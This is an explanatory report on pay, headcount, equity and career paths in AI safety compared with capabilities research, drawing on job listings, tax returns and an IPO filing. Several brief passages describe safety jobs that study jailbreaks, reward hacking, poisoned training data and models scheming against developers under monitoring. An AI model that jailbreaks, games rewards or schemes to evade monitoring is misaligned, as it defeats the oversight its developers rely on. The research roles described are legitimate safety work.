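# Pay, prestige and burnout in AI safety careers compared with capabilities research

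## Who works on AI safety, and how their careers can be compared with capabilities work

AI safety research is technical or policy work that mainly aims to prevent harm from AI systems, while capabilities research mainly aims to make those systems more capable. Much of the work in both fields is machine learning, and they draw on many of the same people, since someone who can train a large language model can usually also run experiments on how it misbehaves. Researchers who choose safety could often have worked on capabilities instead, and the choice may affect their pay, their standing among colleagues, their risk of burnout and how long they stay.

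### One job of each kind

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, hires for both safety and capabilities work. Its advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is for a safety job on a team that works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. A new hire might train a language model to defeat the company's own safety techniques and measure how well it succeeds, or build tools to test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

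The capabilities job, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, is on the team that runs the first stage of building a model, when it learns from very large amounts of text. Sample projects include comparing how efficiently different versions of the Transformer (the standard design for language models) use computing power, and scaling a training run to thousands of graphics processors.

### Where the line blurs

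The same pre-training advertisement also lists a project on visualizing a model's internals. This is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which most people consider safety work.

Post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a product, is even harder to classify as safety or capabilities work. Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* describes the purpose of the work as improving "capabilities, alignment, and safety". Anthropic's *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* also covers both. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so a better one makes Claude more useful. The person in that job also studies a standard safety problem called reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without doing what its trainers wanted.

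Safety evaluations are also hard to separate from capabilities work. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether scores on common safety benchmarks track general capability and training compute across chat models. If they do, a team can report safety progress when it has only built a more capable model. An earlier paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), had proposed the criterion that safety work should improve safety while adding little to general capability. Its example was anomaly detection, which researchers could improve without much effect on a model's other capabilities.

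That criterion is more useful for sorting research results than careers, because an employer hires someone onto a team before anyone knows what the results will be. The definition based on main aim is easier to apply to a person, though it doesn't clearly classify post-training staff, whose job titles won't always show whether they belong under safety or capabilities.

People also disagree about how broadly to define "harm". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad definition of AI safety that counts any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. It also observes that the field uses a narrower definition in practice, even though many safety researchers would probably accept the broad one if asked. A university researcher who studies unfair lending algorithms counts as a safety researcher under the broad definition but usually not under the narrow one. Most of the evidence on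 pay and strain concerns the narrower group.

### Who employs safety researchers

Safety researchers work for several kinds of employer, which differ greatly in how they pay and for how long. The figures below are technical full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time people count as one) from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count posted on forums that safety researchers use.

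| Employer | Examples, with technical FTEs in the 2025 count |
|---|---|
| Frontier labs, which train the most capable models | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 |
| Nonprofits | METR 31, Redwood Research 10 |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute 50 |
| Universities | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 |
| Start-ups | Goodfire 29, Gray Swan AI 3 |
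| Fellowship programmes | MATS 20 |

Many people enter the field through fellowships, which are paid training or research placements lasting weeks or months. Other researchers live on personal grants and have no employer, so a count by organisation mostly leaves them out.

Adding five people at Meta to the table's figures for the labs gives 90 of roughly 600 technical FTEs, or about one in seven. That share is probably too low because of the counting method.

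### How many people there are

The 2025 count was about 600 FTEs in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in total. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. For the 2025 count, the author used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. For non-technical groups, the author guessed what fraction of the staff to include. The totals are therefore sums of one person's informed estimates. The published tables add up to 645 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs, which differ slightly from the figures in the text, partly because the technical table includes groups that have closed.

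Readers who worked at some of the listed organisations objected in the comments, and their objections run in both directions:

- A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, against 10 in the table. He also argued that the method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses academics who do the work under another name.
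- The same commenter noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that use the safety label openly.
- A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed at 25, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.
- Several labs had no entry in the non-technical list. Anthropic still has none.

The author accepted most of this and added that the count would miss people who split their time between safety and ordinary model evaluation. The first commenter expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting, which seems right given later estimates by others. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in early 2026, says 1,100 may be an undercount and guesses "a few thousand people". The charity's co-founder Benjamin Todd is confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people work on misalignment,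 meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. He says 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates, which remain unpublished.

Nobody appears to have published a full recount for 2026, but partial updates exist. The UK's AI Security Institute now reports more than 100 technical staff, double its figure in the table. Olson (2026) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people at the labs focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, gives her tally as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

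About 200 of those 373 were at OpenAI. The 2025 count has 25 people there, including both technical and non-technical staff. An eightfold difference within months more likely reflects different definitions of safety staff than hiring in between. The commentary points out that Olson's figure comes without a definition, and that alignment research, attacking models to find weaknesses, policy and moderating user behaviour are different jobs. A comparison of safety and capabilities pay at OpenAI would give different results for the group of 25 and the group of 200.

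Counting papers avoids the problem of job titles but has problems of its own. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, from 2026, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. The share about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list. The project missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, which is far too few to account for the other 804 papers. Most of the growth in published safety research seems to come from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss.

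These people may have different careers from the ones in the table. A doctoral student who writes one paper on jailbreaks and then joins a product team has contributed to the 8.3% without ever taking a safety job. Counting conference papers also misses some work that employers pay for. Anthropic lists AI control (keeping a system safe even if it tries to misbehave) among its alignment team's main topics, but the classifier found only nine papers on it in eight years.

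These numbers depend heavily on how AI safety is defined. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project, used a deliberately broad definition of safety and put it at about 2% of all AI research through 2023, or some 45,000 articles since 2018. The conference project found 2,328 papers. Classifications also differ on what the field used to study. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on interpretability and understanding falls from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work that attacks or constrains models grows from 18% to 60%. In the conference project's data, adversarial robustness, which concerns resistance to hostile inputs, was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. The early years contain few papers, so small differences in sorting rules can change the shares substantially.

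### Pay, attrition and burnout in plain words

Total compensation is one year's salary, bonus and equity. Equity means shares, or units that behave like shares, which an employee receives over several years. A grant of $400,000 in shares spread over four years adds $100,000 a year at the price on the day of the grant. If the company triples in value, the shares add $300,000 a year, and if it fails they add nothing. Staff at a private company may also have to wait a long time before they can sell. Two people with the same salary and grants of the same dollar value can end up with very different total compensation because one joined a year earlier.

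Attrition, the share of people who leave in a given period, depends on whether it is measured for an employer or for the whole field. An alignment researcher who moves from OpenAI to a nonprofit counts toward the company's attrition but not the field's.

Burnout means exhaustion, detachment from the work and reduced effectiveness after prolonged stress on the job. Many surveys don't define it and leave respondents to decide whether they have it, so people who answer "yes" may have had anything from a bad month to a collapse.

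### Three comparisons that people confuse

Claims that safety work pays less, or pays just as well, often talk past each other because they compare different people.

Comparing safety and capabilities staff at the same company holds the employer and the kind of equity fixed, so it comes closest to showing what a company will pay for each type of work. It still doesn't isolate the work completely, because the jobs can list different qualifications. Anthropic, for instance, lists an advanced degree among the qualifications for the pre-training job but not for the alignment job.

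Another comparison is between safety staff outside the labs and capabilities staff inside them. The pay gap between these groups is much larger, but it combines the effects of the type of work and the type of employer. A professor who does capabilities research also earns less than a lab's engineers.

Another comparison is between a person's pay in a safety role and what they could earn in the capabilities role open to them. This difference is the compensation gap in the strict sense, and it matters most to someone choosing a job. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Xander Davies, a computer scientist who chose the UK institute over a tech job in San Francisco after Harvard and leads a team there that attacks AI models. The size of the gap is rarely public, because people seldom publish the offers they turned down. For some safety researchers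 it may be zero or negative, since not everyone at a nonprofit could get a lab job.

An invented example shows how far the comparisons can diverge. An engineer earns $180,000 evaluating models at a nonprofit and has two offers from one lab, $400,000 on its alignment team and $450,000 in pre-training. The pre-training offer pays $270,000 more than the current job, but $220,000 of that comes from changing employer and only $50,000 from changing the kind of work. Saying that safety pays 40% of what capabilities pays would be arithmetically correct here, but it would mislead anyone who took it to describe how labs value safety.

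### What each type of source can show

For questions about pay, the available sources rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

1. Tax filings. US nonprofits must report what they paid their leaders and some of their best-paid staff on a public return, Form 990. These are actual payments to named people, but they appear late and reveal little about current pay at the frontier labs, since companies do not file this return.
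2. Pay bands, the minimum and maximum salary in a job advertisement. The employer states them, usually without equity, and a wide band reveals little about where most hires land. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, adds that postings show the roles a company wants to fill and not its current staff, and that one listing may produce ten hires or none. Bands also age quickly. Anthropic offered $315,000–340,000 for the alignment job in a copy from January 2026, and by March the band in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) was $350,000–500,000.
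3. Self-reported pay on salary websites. This can include equity, which the bands leave out. But contributors choose whether to post, few of them identify themselves as safety staff, and they may value the same shares at different prices.
4. Surveys of people in the field. Samples tend to be small and self-selected, and people who have already left seldom receive the questionnaire.
5. Press interviews and public resignations. One person's account can explain a decision in detail, but it can't show how common that decision is.

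The ranking of evidence is different for burnout and attrition. Surveys are the best evidence for both, despite their faults, because tax returns contain no information about exhaustion. Interviews are better evidence than any pay data of why people leave.

The pay multiples that circulate online are weaker evidence than any of these. Several web pages claim, in nearly the same form, that safety leaders earn a small fraction of what capabilities leaders earn. The pages are machine-written and offer no primary data, such as a filing, advertisement or survey, that would let a reader reproduce the figure or tell which of the three comparisons it is meant to describe. The claim is no more reliable for appearing on many sites, because the pages copy one another.

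## Pay for safety and capabilities roles inside the same company

In mid-2026 OpenAI advertised the same salary range for a safety job and a capabilities job on closely related problems. This is good evidence about salaries at OpenAI but much weaker evidence about total compensation, because salary is probably less than half of what a typical researcher at a frontier lab earns, and the labs don't advertise the rest.

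### How a lab sets pay

A large technology company usually starts by assigning a new hire a level, or grade of seniority. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that an ordinary frontier lab researcher earns about a million dollars a year, based on pay that researchers at OpenAI's L4 and L5 levels reported to the website Levels.fyi.

Each level has a pay band, and the lab picks a salary within it. OpenAI's advertisement for *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* lists location, knowledge, skills and experience as reasons salaries vary. Staff also receive equity, and some receive performance bonuses.

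A lab often sets an equity grant as a dollar amount, say $1 million, and divides it by the current share price to get the number of shares it promises. The shares vest (become the employee's property) in instalments over several years, and someone who leaves early normally loses the unvested shares. The grant can be restricted stock units, which turn into shares as they vest, or stock options, which let the employee buy shares later at a price fixed in advance.

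Pay keeps changing after someone is hired. Many technology companies give employees further equity grants so that they still have equity to vest after the first grant has fully vested. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run Anthropic, received new grants in February and July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). A lab may also raise someone's pay to keep them from accepting an outside offer. OpenAI reserves the right to change pay at any time based on individual performance, team or company results, or market conditions.

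Team results and market conditions are the two items on that list that could make pay differ between safety and capabilities staff. If OpenAI thought a pre-training team had produced more value than a safety team, it could reward the pre-training team without changing any advertised band. Market conditions affect pay through counter-offers. A pre-training researcher with an offer from Meta can ask OpenAI to match it, while a safety researcher whose only other offer comes from a nonprofit has much less bargaining power. How much this matters depends on how many safety researchers could also get a capabilities offer, and on whether their managers believe they would take it, since a manager has little reason to match an offer they think the researcher would refuse.

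### Advertised salaries

The most closely matched safety and capabilities jobs are on OpenAI's careers pages. Both concern recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The capabilities hire, a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, builds agents that automate the company's research. The safety hire prepares for the risk that people lose control of such systems, for example by testing whether monitoring would catch a model that schemes against its developers.

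In the spring, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reported a salary range of $295,000 to $445,000 for the safety job and compared it to a senior machine learning engineer's pay at a frontier lab. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's listing for the job, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, on the job board Built In has the same range.

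Other safety listings help show how much pay bands vary within a company. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* is a role looking for unsafe behaviour during a model's first stage of training. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) is a role on the team that tracks severe risks and also hires for the self-improvement safety role. Anthropic has two listings for alignment work, the one from March 2026 and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), which a job board posted in June.

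All the jobs in the table are in San Francisco, though by October OpenAI was also offering the self-improvement safety role in London.

| Company | Role | Kind of work | Listing from | Salary, without equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Self-improvement safety | Safety | June 2026 | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement research | Capabilities | August 2026 | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Pretraining safety | Safety | June 2026 | $295,000–445,000 |
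| OpenAI | Preparedness | Safety | January 2026 | $310,000–460,000 |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement safety | Safety | October 2026 | $380,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment science | Safety | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment | Safety | June 2026 | $350,000 |

The matched pair in the first two rows has identical pay ranges. Pretraining safety has the same range, which suggests that OpenAI was using one standard range for many research jobs that summer. OpenAI did not give safety work a lower range, as a company that valued it less could have done.

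The match isn't perfect. OpenAI gives no level for either self-improvement job, so equal seniority is an assumption (Built In tags the safety role as mid-level). The two jobs also overlap, since both include measuring how much of the company's research AI has taken over. And the pay band is $150,000 wide, so the advertisements would look the same even if OpenAI hired every capabilities researcher near the top of it and every safety researcher near the bottom.

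By October the safety band had risen by $85,000 at the bottom and $55,000 at the top. OpenAI may also have raised its capabilities bands in the ten weeks between August and October, so comparing the October safety band with the August capabilities band could wrongly suggest that the company pays safety researchers more. The safety job itself may have grown. In the spring it involved defending models against poisoned training data, interpreting their reasoning and monitoring automation. By October it covered any measure against loss of control and might include managing staff.

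Anthropic's alignment band had already changed even more sharply in early 2026. Bands are changing so fast that listings from different seasons are hard to compare. The flat $350,000 listed in June is probably the bottom of the March band, with the top missing from the job board's copy. Neither Anthropic listing shows whether the company pays more for pre-training, and OpenAI's equal bands don't mean that bands are equal at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

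Senior safety posts can pay more than any of these bands. OpenAI offered its next Head of Preparedness a base salary of $555,000 plus equity, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI Seeks Expert to Manage Growing Risk of Self-Improving AI*. This is the salary for one executive job, and showing a pay gap in either direction would require the salary of a capabilities research executive of the same rank.

### What equal salaries can hide

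OpenAI's advertisements mention equity for both safety and capabilities jobs, but none gives the size of the grant, which can make a big difference to total pay.

Two researchers at the same lab each have a salary of $400,000 and no bonus. The safety researcher also has a grant of $800,000 in stock units, vesting evenly over four years, and the capabilities researcher has a grant of $2.4 million on the same terms. At the share price on the day of the grant, the safety researcher receives $200,000 in stock each year and the capabilities researcher $600,000. The table shows their total compensation for one year if the share price stays the same, doubles or halves before any units vest.

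| Share price | Safety researcher | Capabilities researcher | Compensation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Doubles | $800,000 | $1,600,000 | $800,000 |
| Halves | $500,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 |

The two researchers have the same advertised pay, but the safety researcher's total compensation is 60% of the capabilities researcher's. That figure would fall to 50% if the share price doubled and rise to 71% if it halved. Surveys of the same two people in different years could therefore find quite different gaps, even if the lab hadn't changed how it values their work. This example assumes that the capabilities researcher has the larger grant, but labs don't publish grants by team, and the larger grant could equally go to the safety researcher.

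When an employee joins can matter more than the size of their grant. A $1 million grant is worth 100,000 shares at $10 each, but 25,000 at $40. If the price later reaches $80, the first grant is worth $8 million and the second $2 million. If a lab hired much of its alignment team early and expanded pre-training later, its safety researchers could end up richer than its newer capabilities staff, even if the newer staff received larger grants in dollars.

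Options swing more in value than stock units do. Suppose an employee has an option to buy a share at $10, the current price. If the price doubles, the employee can buy the share and sell it for a $10 profit. If the price halves, exercising the option would lose money, whereas a stock unit would still be worth $5. To make up for this, companies usually grant more options than units for the same nominal value, so two grants are hard to compare without knowing their terms.

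Employees also need someone to buy their shares. At a private company, that often means waiting for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy stock from staff. Anthropic completed one in the spring of 2026. Employees chose to sell fewer shares than the offer allowed, so some investors got less than they wanted, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Many employees were apparently willing to wait for the cash in the hope of a higher price.

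Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November made it easier for employees to sell their shares. But employees other than the founders could sell only 10% of their stock on the first trading day, with another 35% to follow after the company reports its 2026 earnings (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). The shares opened that day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*), so an employee who sold at the opening price got about 15% more per share than one who sold at the close. Google DeepMind's staff have less of this problem because their equity is in its parent company, Alphabet, whose shares have traded publicly for years.

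Some people in safety also care about how much they can donate. Anthropic offers optional matching when employees donate equity, which increases the donation without increasing the employee's pay. Unvested equity also gives people a reason to stay in a job they might otherwise leave.

### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic published details of its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, and in later updates, as a company must before it can list its shares in the United States. These documents contain much better pay data than the labs had published before, but almost all of it is for the company as a whole.

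Anthropic reported $1.7 billion in employee compensation expenses for the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average at $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. This is close to Epoch AI's rough estimate for an ordinary lab researcher, though Anthropic's average covers all employees, including lawyers and salespeople.

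Dividing the quarter's expenses by the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed on September 30 reproduces the average almost exactly. If the company grew during the quarter, its average headcount was below 5,300, so the true cost per person was somewhat higher. Accounting costs also differ from what employees gain. A company generally books a stock award at its grant-date value, so a later rise in the share price can make an employee rich without appearing in the expenses.

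Anthropic staff had accumulated equity worth far more than a year's pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) uses figures from the final prospectus, which lists about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion stock units. At the IPO price of $83, these are worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per employee.

Several things make that average misleading as a measure of anyone's pay:

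- Employees have to pay an average of $2.91 per share to exercise their options, about $5.2 billion in total. They owe taxes as well.
- The stock units, worth about $85 billion at the IPO price, had not yet vested. Employees still have to stay at the company to earn them.
- Some people hold vastly more than others. According to estimates that Cameron relays from Hill.com, up to 2,800 employees have holdings above $10 million and 600 early employees have more than $100 million. If that is about right, the typical employee's holdings are much closer to $10 million than to $44 million.

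None of this shows what any team earns. If 300 of the 5,300 employees worked on safety and each earned half the company average, the average for everyone else would be only 3% above the company-wide figure. A reader of the filing therefore couldn't tell whether safety staff were paid half as much as their colleagues or twice as much. Measuring a gap would require Anthropic to publish pay by team and level, along with the dates of its equity grants.

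The seven co-founders are the only people in these filings whose pay can be compared by type of work, and Anthropic states in the filing that "each co-founder is paid equal compensation." Chris Olah, who is best known for interpretability, is therefore paid the same as Tom Brown, the first author of the paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. Gerut found that every founder had 2,185,400 options ready to exercise and 639,500 stock units due to vest after the IPO.

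Anthropic gives full pay figures only for the Amodeis, because it doesn't count the other five founders as executive officers. Gerut infers from the matching holdings that the others received the same awards. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant Gerut interviewed, called equal treatment of founders unusual and said pay usually diverges as it becomes more closely linked to people's positions. Equal pay among founders doesn't show that a company pays its alignment and pre-training staff equally, because founders share control of the company, while ordinary employees have to negotiate with it.

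### The largest individual offers

From 2025 on, Meta tried to hire leading researchers away from competitors with packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. The contracts aren't public, and Epoch AI calls the $100 million packages for OpenAI researchers "alleged". Kabir mentions one researcher who joined Meta with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion and left in September 2026 after only a year. If that package vested over several years, as most equity does, the researcher may have collected only a fraction of it.

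Epoch AI says superstar researchers earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues. It argues that a much smaller difference in skill could produce this pay gap through the superstar effect, an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen. The effect requires two conditions.

First, one person's work has to reach a very large market, as a song can. US Bureau of Labor Statistics data fit this pattern, with an actor at the 90th percentile earning 4.2 times as much as the median actor. The ratio is 1.4 for truck drivers, who can each drive only one truck at a time. AI research resembles acting in this respect, because ChatGPT's nearly one billion users all rely on the same few underlying models.

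Second, an employer has to be unable to replace one excellent person with several good ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab with enough computing power for ten large experiments. A star can draw insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring a second very good researcher doesn't help much, because that person tends to find the same two insights. If we assume, for illustration, that each insight is worth $100 million to the lab, it would make sense to pay the star up to $100 million more than the other researcher, even though the star found only one and a half times as many insights.

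Epoch AI notes that competition between labs could also push pay well above what the research is worth to society. If a lab believes that the winner of a race to automate human work could earn trillions of dollars a year, even a small improvement in its chances of winning is worth a great deal to it.

The argument is plausible but hard to test. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure how skilled a researcher is, so nobody can say how much of the pay gap comes from skill and how much from the superstar effect. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many of them manage teams. A lab might pay for either, even if the researcher's own ideas were ordinary. Labs may also overestimate how much individual researchers matter. If there are many star researchers, another one adds less, which should hold their pay down.

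Much of this should apply to safety researchers too. A better method for catching deceptive behaviour could go into every copy of a model, and safety teams also have to choose which experiments get scarce computing power. The main difference is who benefits. A lab can sell a more capable model, but if it prevents a disaster, most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the lab. Safety researchers may also know fewer secrets, because labs have more reason to publish safety methods, and a competitor can read a paper without hiring its author.

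Companies also have a commercial reason to pay top safety researchers well. OpenAI describes reducing severe risks as "paramount" to its ability to keep deploying models safely. If a safety problem could delay a major release, a researcher who solves it is worth a lot to the company. Competitors might also bid for post-training staff for their safety or capabilities skills, since their work covers both.

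Even so, there appears to be no public case of a nine-figure offer for safety work. The reported packages were part of a competition to build more capable models. This is only weak evidence that safety researchers never get such offers, since most offers stay private and the press is more likely to hear about the most dramatic ones.

Some safety researchers have almost certainly made nine-figure sums without an offer on the scale of Meta's, by joining Anthropic early and holding stock as its price rose. Fore cites an estimate that at least 400 of Anthropic's early hires hold stock worth $100 million or more, and each co-founder, including Olah, has a stake of about $19.9 billion. Anthropic has employed alignment and interpretability researchers from early on, so it would be surprising if none of them were among the 400. A safety researcher who joined in 2021 may well be richer than a capabilities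 researcher who joined in 2026 with a much larger grant.

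## Pay at nonprofits, government institutes and universities

Nonprofits have no shares to give their staff, so they pay them in salary and benefits. A few nonprofits now match the salaries that frontier labs advertise, while others offer less than half as much. Pay at US nonprofits is easier to study than pay at labs because nonprofits file Form 990 returns, though these cover senior staff much better than junior staff.

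### Ryan Kidd's compilation

A June 2025 post in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* gives pay data for 2019 to 2023 from many organisations in AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Kidd co-directs the fellowship programme MATS, which was reviewing its own salaries at the time. He took the figures from Nonprofit Explorer, a database of Form 990 returns run by the news organisation ProPublica.

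The most common level of pay in 2023 was about $178,000. Kidd concluded that staff at these organisations earn a lot, but that organisations of similar size, such as the technical safety research nonprofits Redwood Research and FAR.AI, pay very different amounts for equivalent roles. He guessed that differences in funding were the main reason and that inconsistent pay policies might also contribute.

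The $178,000 is a mode, the peak of the distribution, and it's easy to mistake for a typical salary. Kidd thought the data roughly followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high earners. The median of a lognormal distribution is always above its mode:

median = mode × e^(σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of pay. Kidd's post doesn't give σ. If it were 0.3, about two-thirds of people would earn between 74% and 135% of the median, and the median would be about $195,000.

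Kidd left out OpenAI's nonprofit. He didn't consider it an AI safety nonprofit, and its best-paid people work for the company instead. This makes sense, because a few nonprofit salaries wouldn't show what OpenAI's researchers earn. He kept Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, even though its best-paid staff probably work for a separate company too. Because it is included, the $178,000 figure covers a mix of researchers, executives and grantmaking staff.

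### Whose pay a tax return lists

Kidd acknowledged that his data miss many people who earn less than $100,000, but argued that this hardly affects the yearly medians because the data look lognormal. He seems to reason that if a large group of low earners were missing, the distribution would look cut off at $100,000 instead of tapering off.

That would be a fair argument if $100,000 were the only cut-off. According to the IRS's *Form 990 Part VII*, a guidance page from the US tax authority, a nonprofit must list:

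- all its current officers, directors and trustees, even the unpaid ones
- up to 20 "key employees", who have certain responsibilities and earn more than $150,000
- its five highest-paid other employees, if they earn at least $100,000.

Under the IRS's *Exempt organization annual reporting requirements*, a manager who reports to the chief executive can still be a key employee if they run a distinct part of the organisation that makes up at least 10% of its activities, or control at least 10% of its budget. Most researchers do neither, so they appear on the return only if they are among the five best-paid of the remaining employees.

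Suppose a nonprofit employs 20 researchers with no management duties, and their salaries rise in steps of $10,000 from $120,000 to $310,000. The return lists only the five highest paid, whose median pay is $290,000, while the median for all 20 is $215,000. Everyone in this example earns more than $100,000, so the error comes entirely from the limit of five, which Kidd's caveat about low earners doesn't cover.

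The limit matters less at a small organisation. FAR.AI had 22 employees in 2024, and its tax return for that year, republished by the tax data website Siviq, lists all six who earned more than $100,000. It therefore shows more clearly how leaving out people below $100,000 affects the median. The median for the six was about $154,000. The other 16 each earned less than $100,000, so the median for all 22 must have been below $100,000.

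That seems to count against Kidd's claim, but some of the employees may have worked for only part of the year. Subtracting the listed salaries from FAR.AI's wage bill leaves an average of about $62,000 for each of the other 16. The employee count includes anyone who worked there at any point in the year, and FAR.AI was growing fast (its spending tripled in 2024). Someone who joined in July on a salary of $130,000 would have earned $65,000 by the end of December. Many of the 16 may therefore have had salaries well above $100,000. The omission clearly matters for pay received in a year, but it may matter much less for annual salaries.

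Some researchers may not be in the payroll figures. FAR.AI says on its page *We are committed to transparency* that it works with independent contractors as well as employees. In 2024 it spent nearly $1 million on miscellaneous outside services, compared with $2.3 million on staff.

At METR, a somewhat larger nonprofit that tests whether advanced models could be dangerous, about half of the $4.1 million salary bill for 2024 went to people whose individual pay isn't public. The rest went to the 11 paid people listed on its return, which is available in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

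Even the listed figures need care:

- **Part-year pay.** ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists five members of Redwood's technical staff in 2023, and four of them left during the year. One who left in June received $178,673, almost exactly Kidd's mode. The same person had received $384,872 in 2022. A reader who took the 2023 figure for an annual salary would conclude that Redwood had cut this person's pay by more than half.
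- **Pay from related organisations.** Returns report this in a separate column. One METR researcher received $184,335 from METR in 2024 and $84,127 from a related organisation. Anyone who copied only the first column would miss nearly a third of that person's pay.

Both problems make pay look lower than it was, while the limit of five makes it look higher. It isn't obvious which effect is larger across Kidd's whole sample. His $178,000 is best read as a rough figure for what senior nonprofit staff received in 2023, not for what a new safety researcher could expect.

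### Why similar jobs pay so differently

The returns support Kidd's observation about Redwood and FAR.AI. The table includes benefits and other compensation. The 2023 figures for FAR.AI come from Lucidodata's *FAR AI INC*, another republished return.

| | Redwood, 2023 | FAR.AI, 2023 | Redwood, 2024 | FAR.AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | $282,000 | $150,000 | $283,000 | $238,000 |
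| Best-paid researcher listed | $322,000 | $116,000 | $323,000 | $144,000 |

The two researchers may not be equally senior (Redwood's had the title of chief scientist by 2024), but only a very large difference in seniority would justify almost three times the pay.

Kidd's guess that funding explains the difference fits FAR.AI fairly well, since its revenue tripled to $24.3 million in 2024 and its chief executive's pay rose by 59%. But it fits Redwood badly, because pay there didn't change that year even though Redwood took in only $22,060 and relied on its reserves. By then FAR.AI was spending about three times as much as Redwood, but FAR.AI's best-paid researcher still earned less than half as much as Redwood's.

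The choice of benchmark may explain more. According to its return, FAR.AI sets wages by looking at what organisations of similar size, field, location and "non-profit nature" pay. METR instead promises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. When Meta or OpenAI raises pay, METR has to raise its own to keep that promise, while a nonprofit that compares itself with other nonprofits can leave its pay unchanged, at least until too many people leave.

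At the salaries advertised in 2026, one METR researcher costs as much as between two and three FAR.AI research engineers. Which is the better use of a nonprofit's fixed budget depends on how much better the METR researcher is. Epoch AI's superstar argument would favour the single hire, though less strongly at a small nonprofit than at a lab that sells to an enormous market.

Two more returns suggest that Redwood was the exception and that pay in the middle of the field was closer to FAR.AI's. At the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, three research engineers each received between $144,000 and $192,000 in 2024, according to Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. The executive director received $321,000, up 45% in a year. Lucidodata's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reports that the organisation, which then hosted MATS, paid two machine learning engineers $151,000 and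 $182,000 in 2023, and the two co-directors of MATS $143,000 and $155,000.

At both organisations, a policy specialist (paid $213,000 at one and $205,000 at the other) earned more than every engineer on the return. This is a little surprising, because engineers are the people labs want to hire. Perhaps nonprofits that don't try to match lab salaries have no reason to pay engineers a premium, or perhaps these two policy specialists were more senior, but two cases are too few to tell.

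### What nonprofits offered in 2026

Tax returns for 2024 are a poor guide to current pay because some nonprofits have since raised their offers sharply. In the spring, METR (2026) advertised a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 for members of its technical staff and said pay could be "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional researchers. Its infrastructure job had the same minimum salary but required at least eight years of experience.

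FAR.AI offers far less. Its *Research Engineer* advertisement lists pay of $100,000 to $190,000, and *far.ai* (2026), the job board Jobera's list of FAR.AI's openings in May, includes a research lead role at $170,000 to $270,000.

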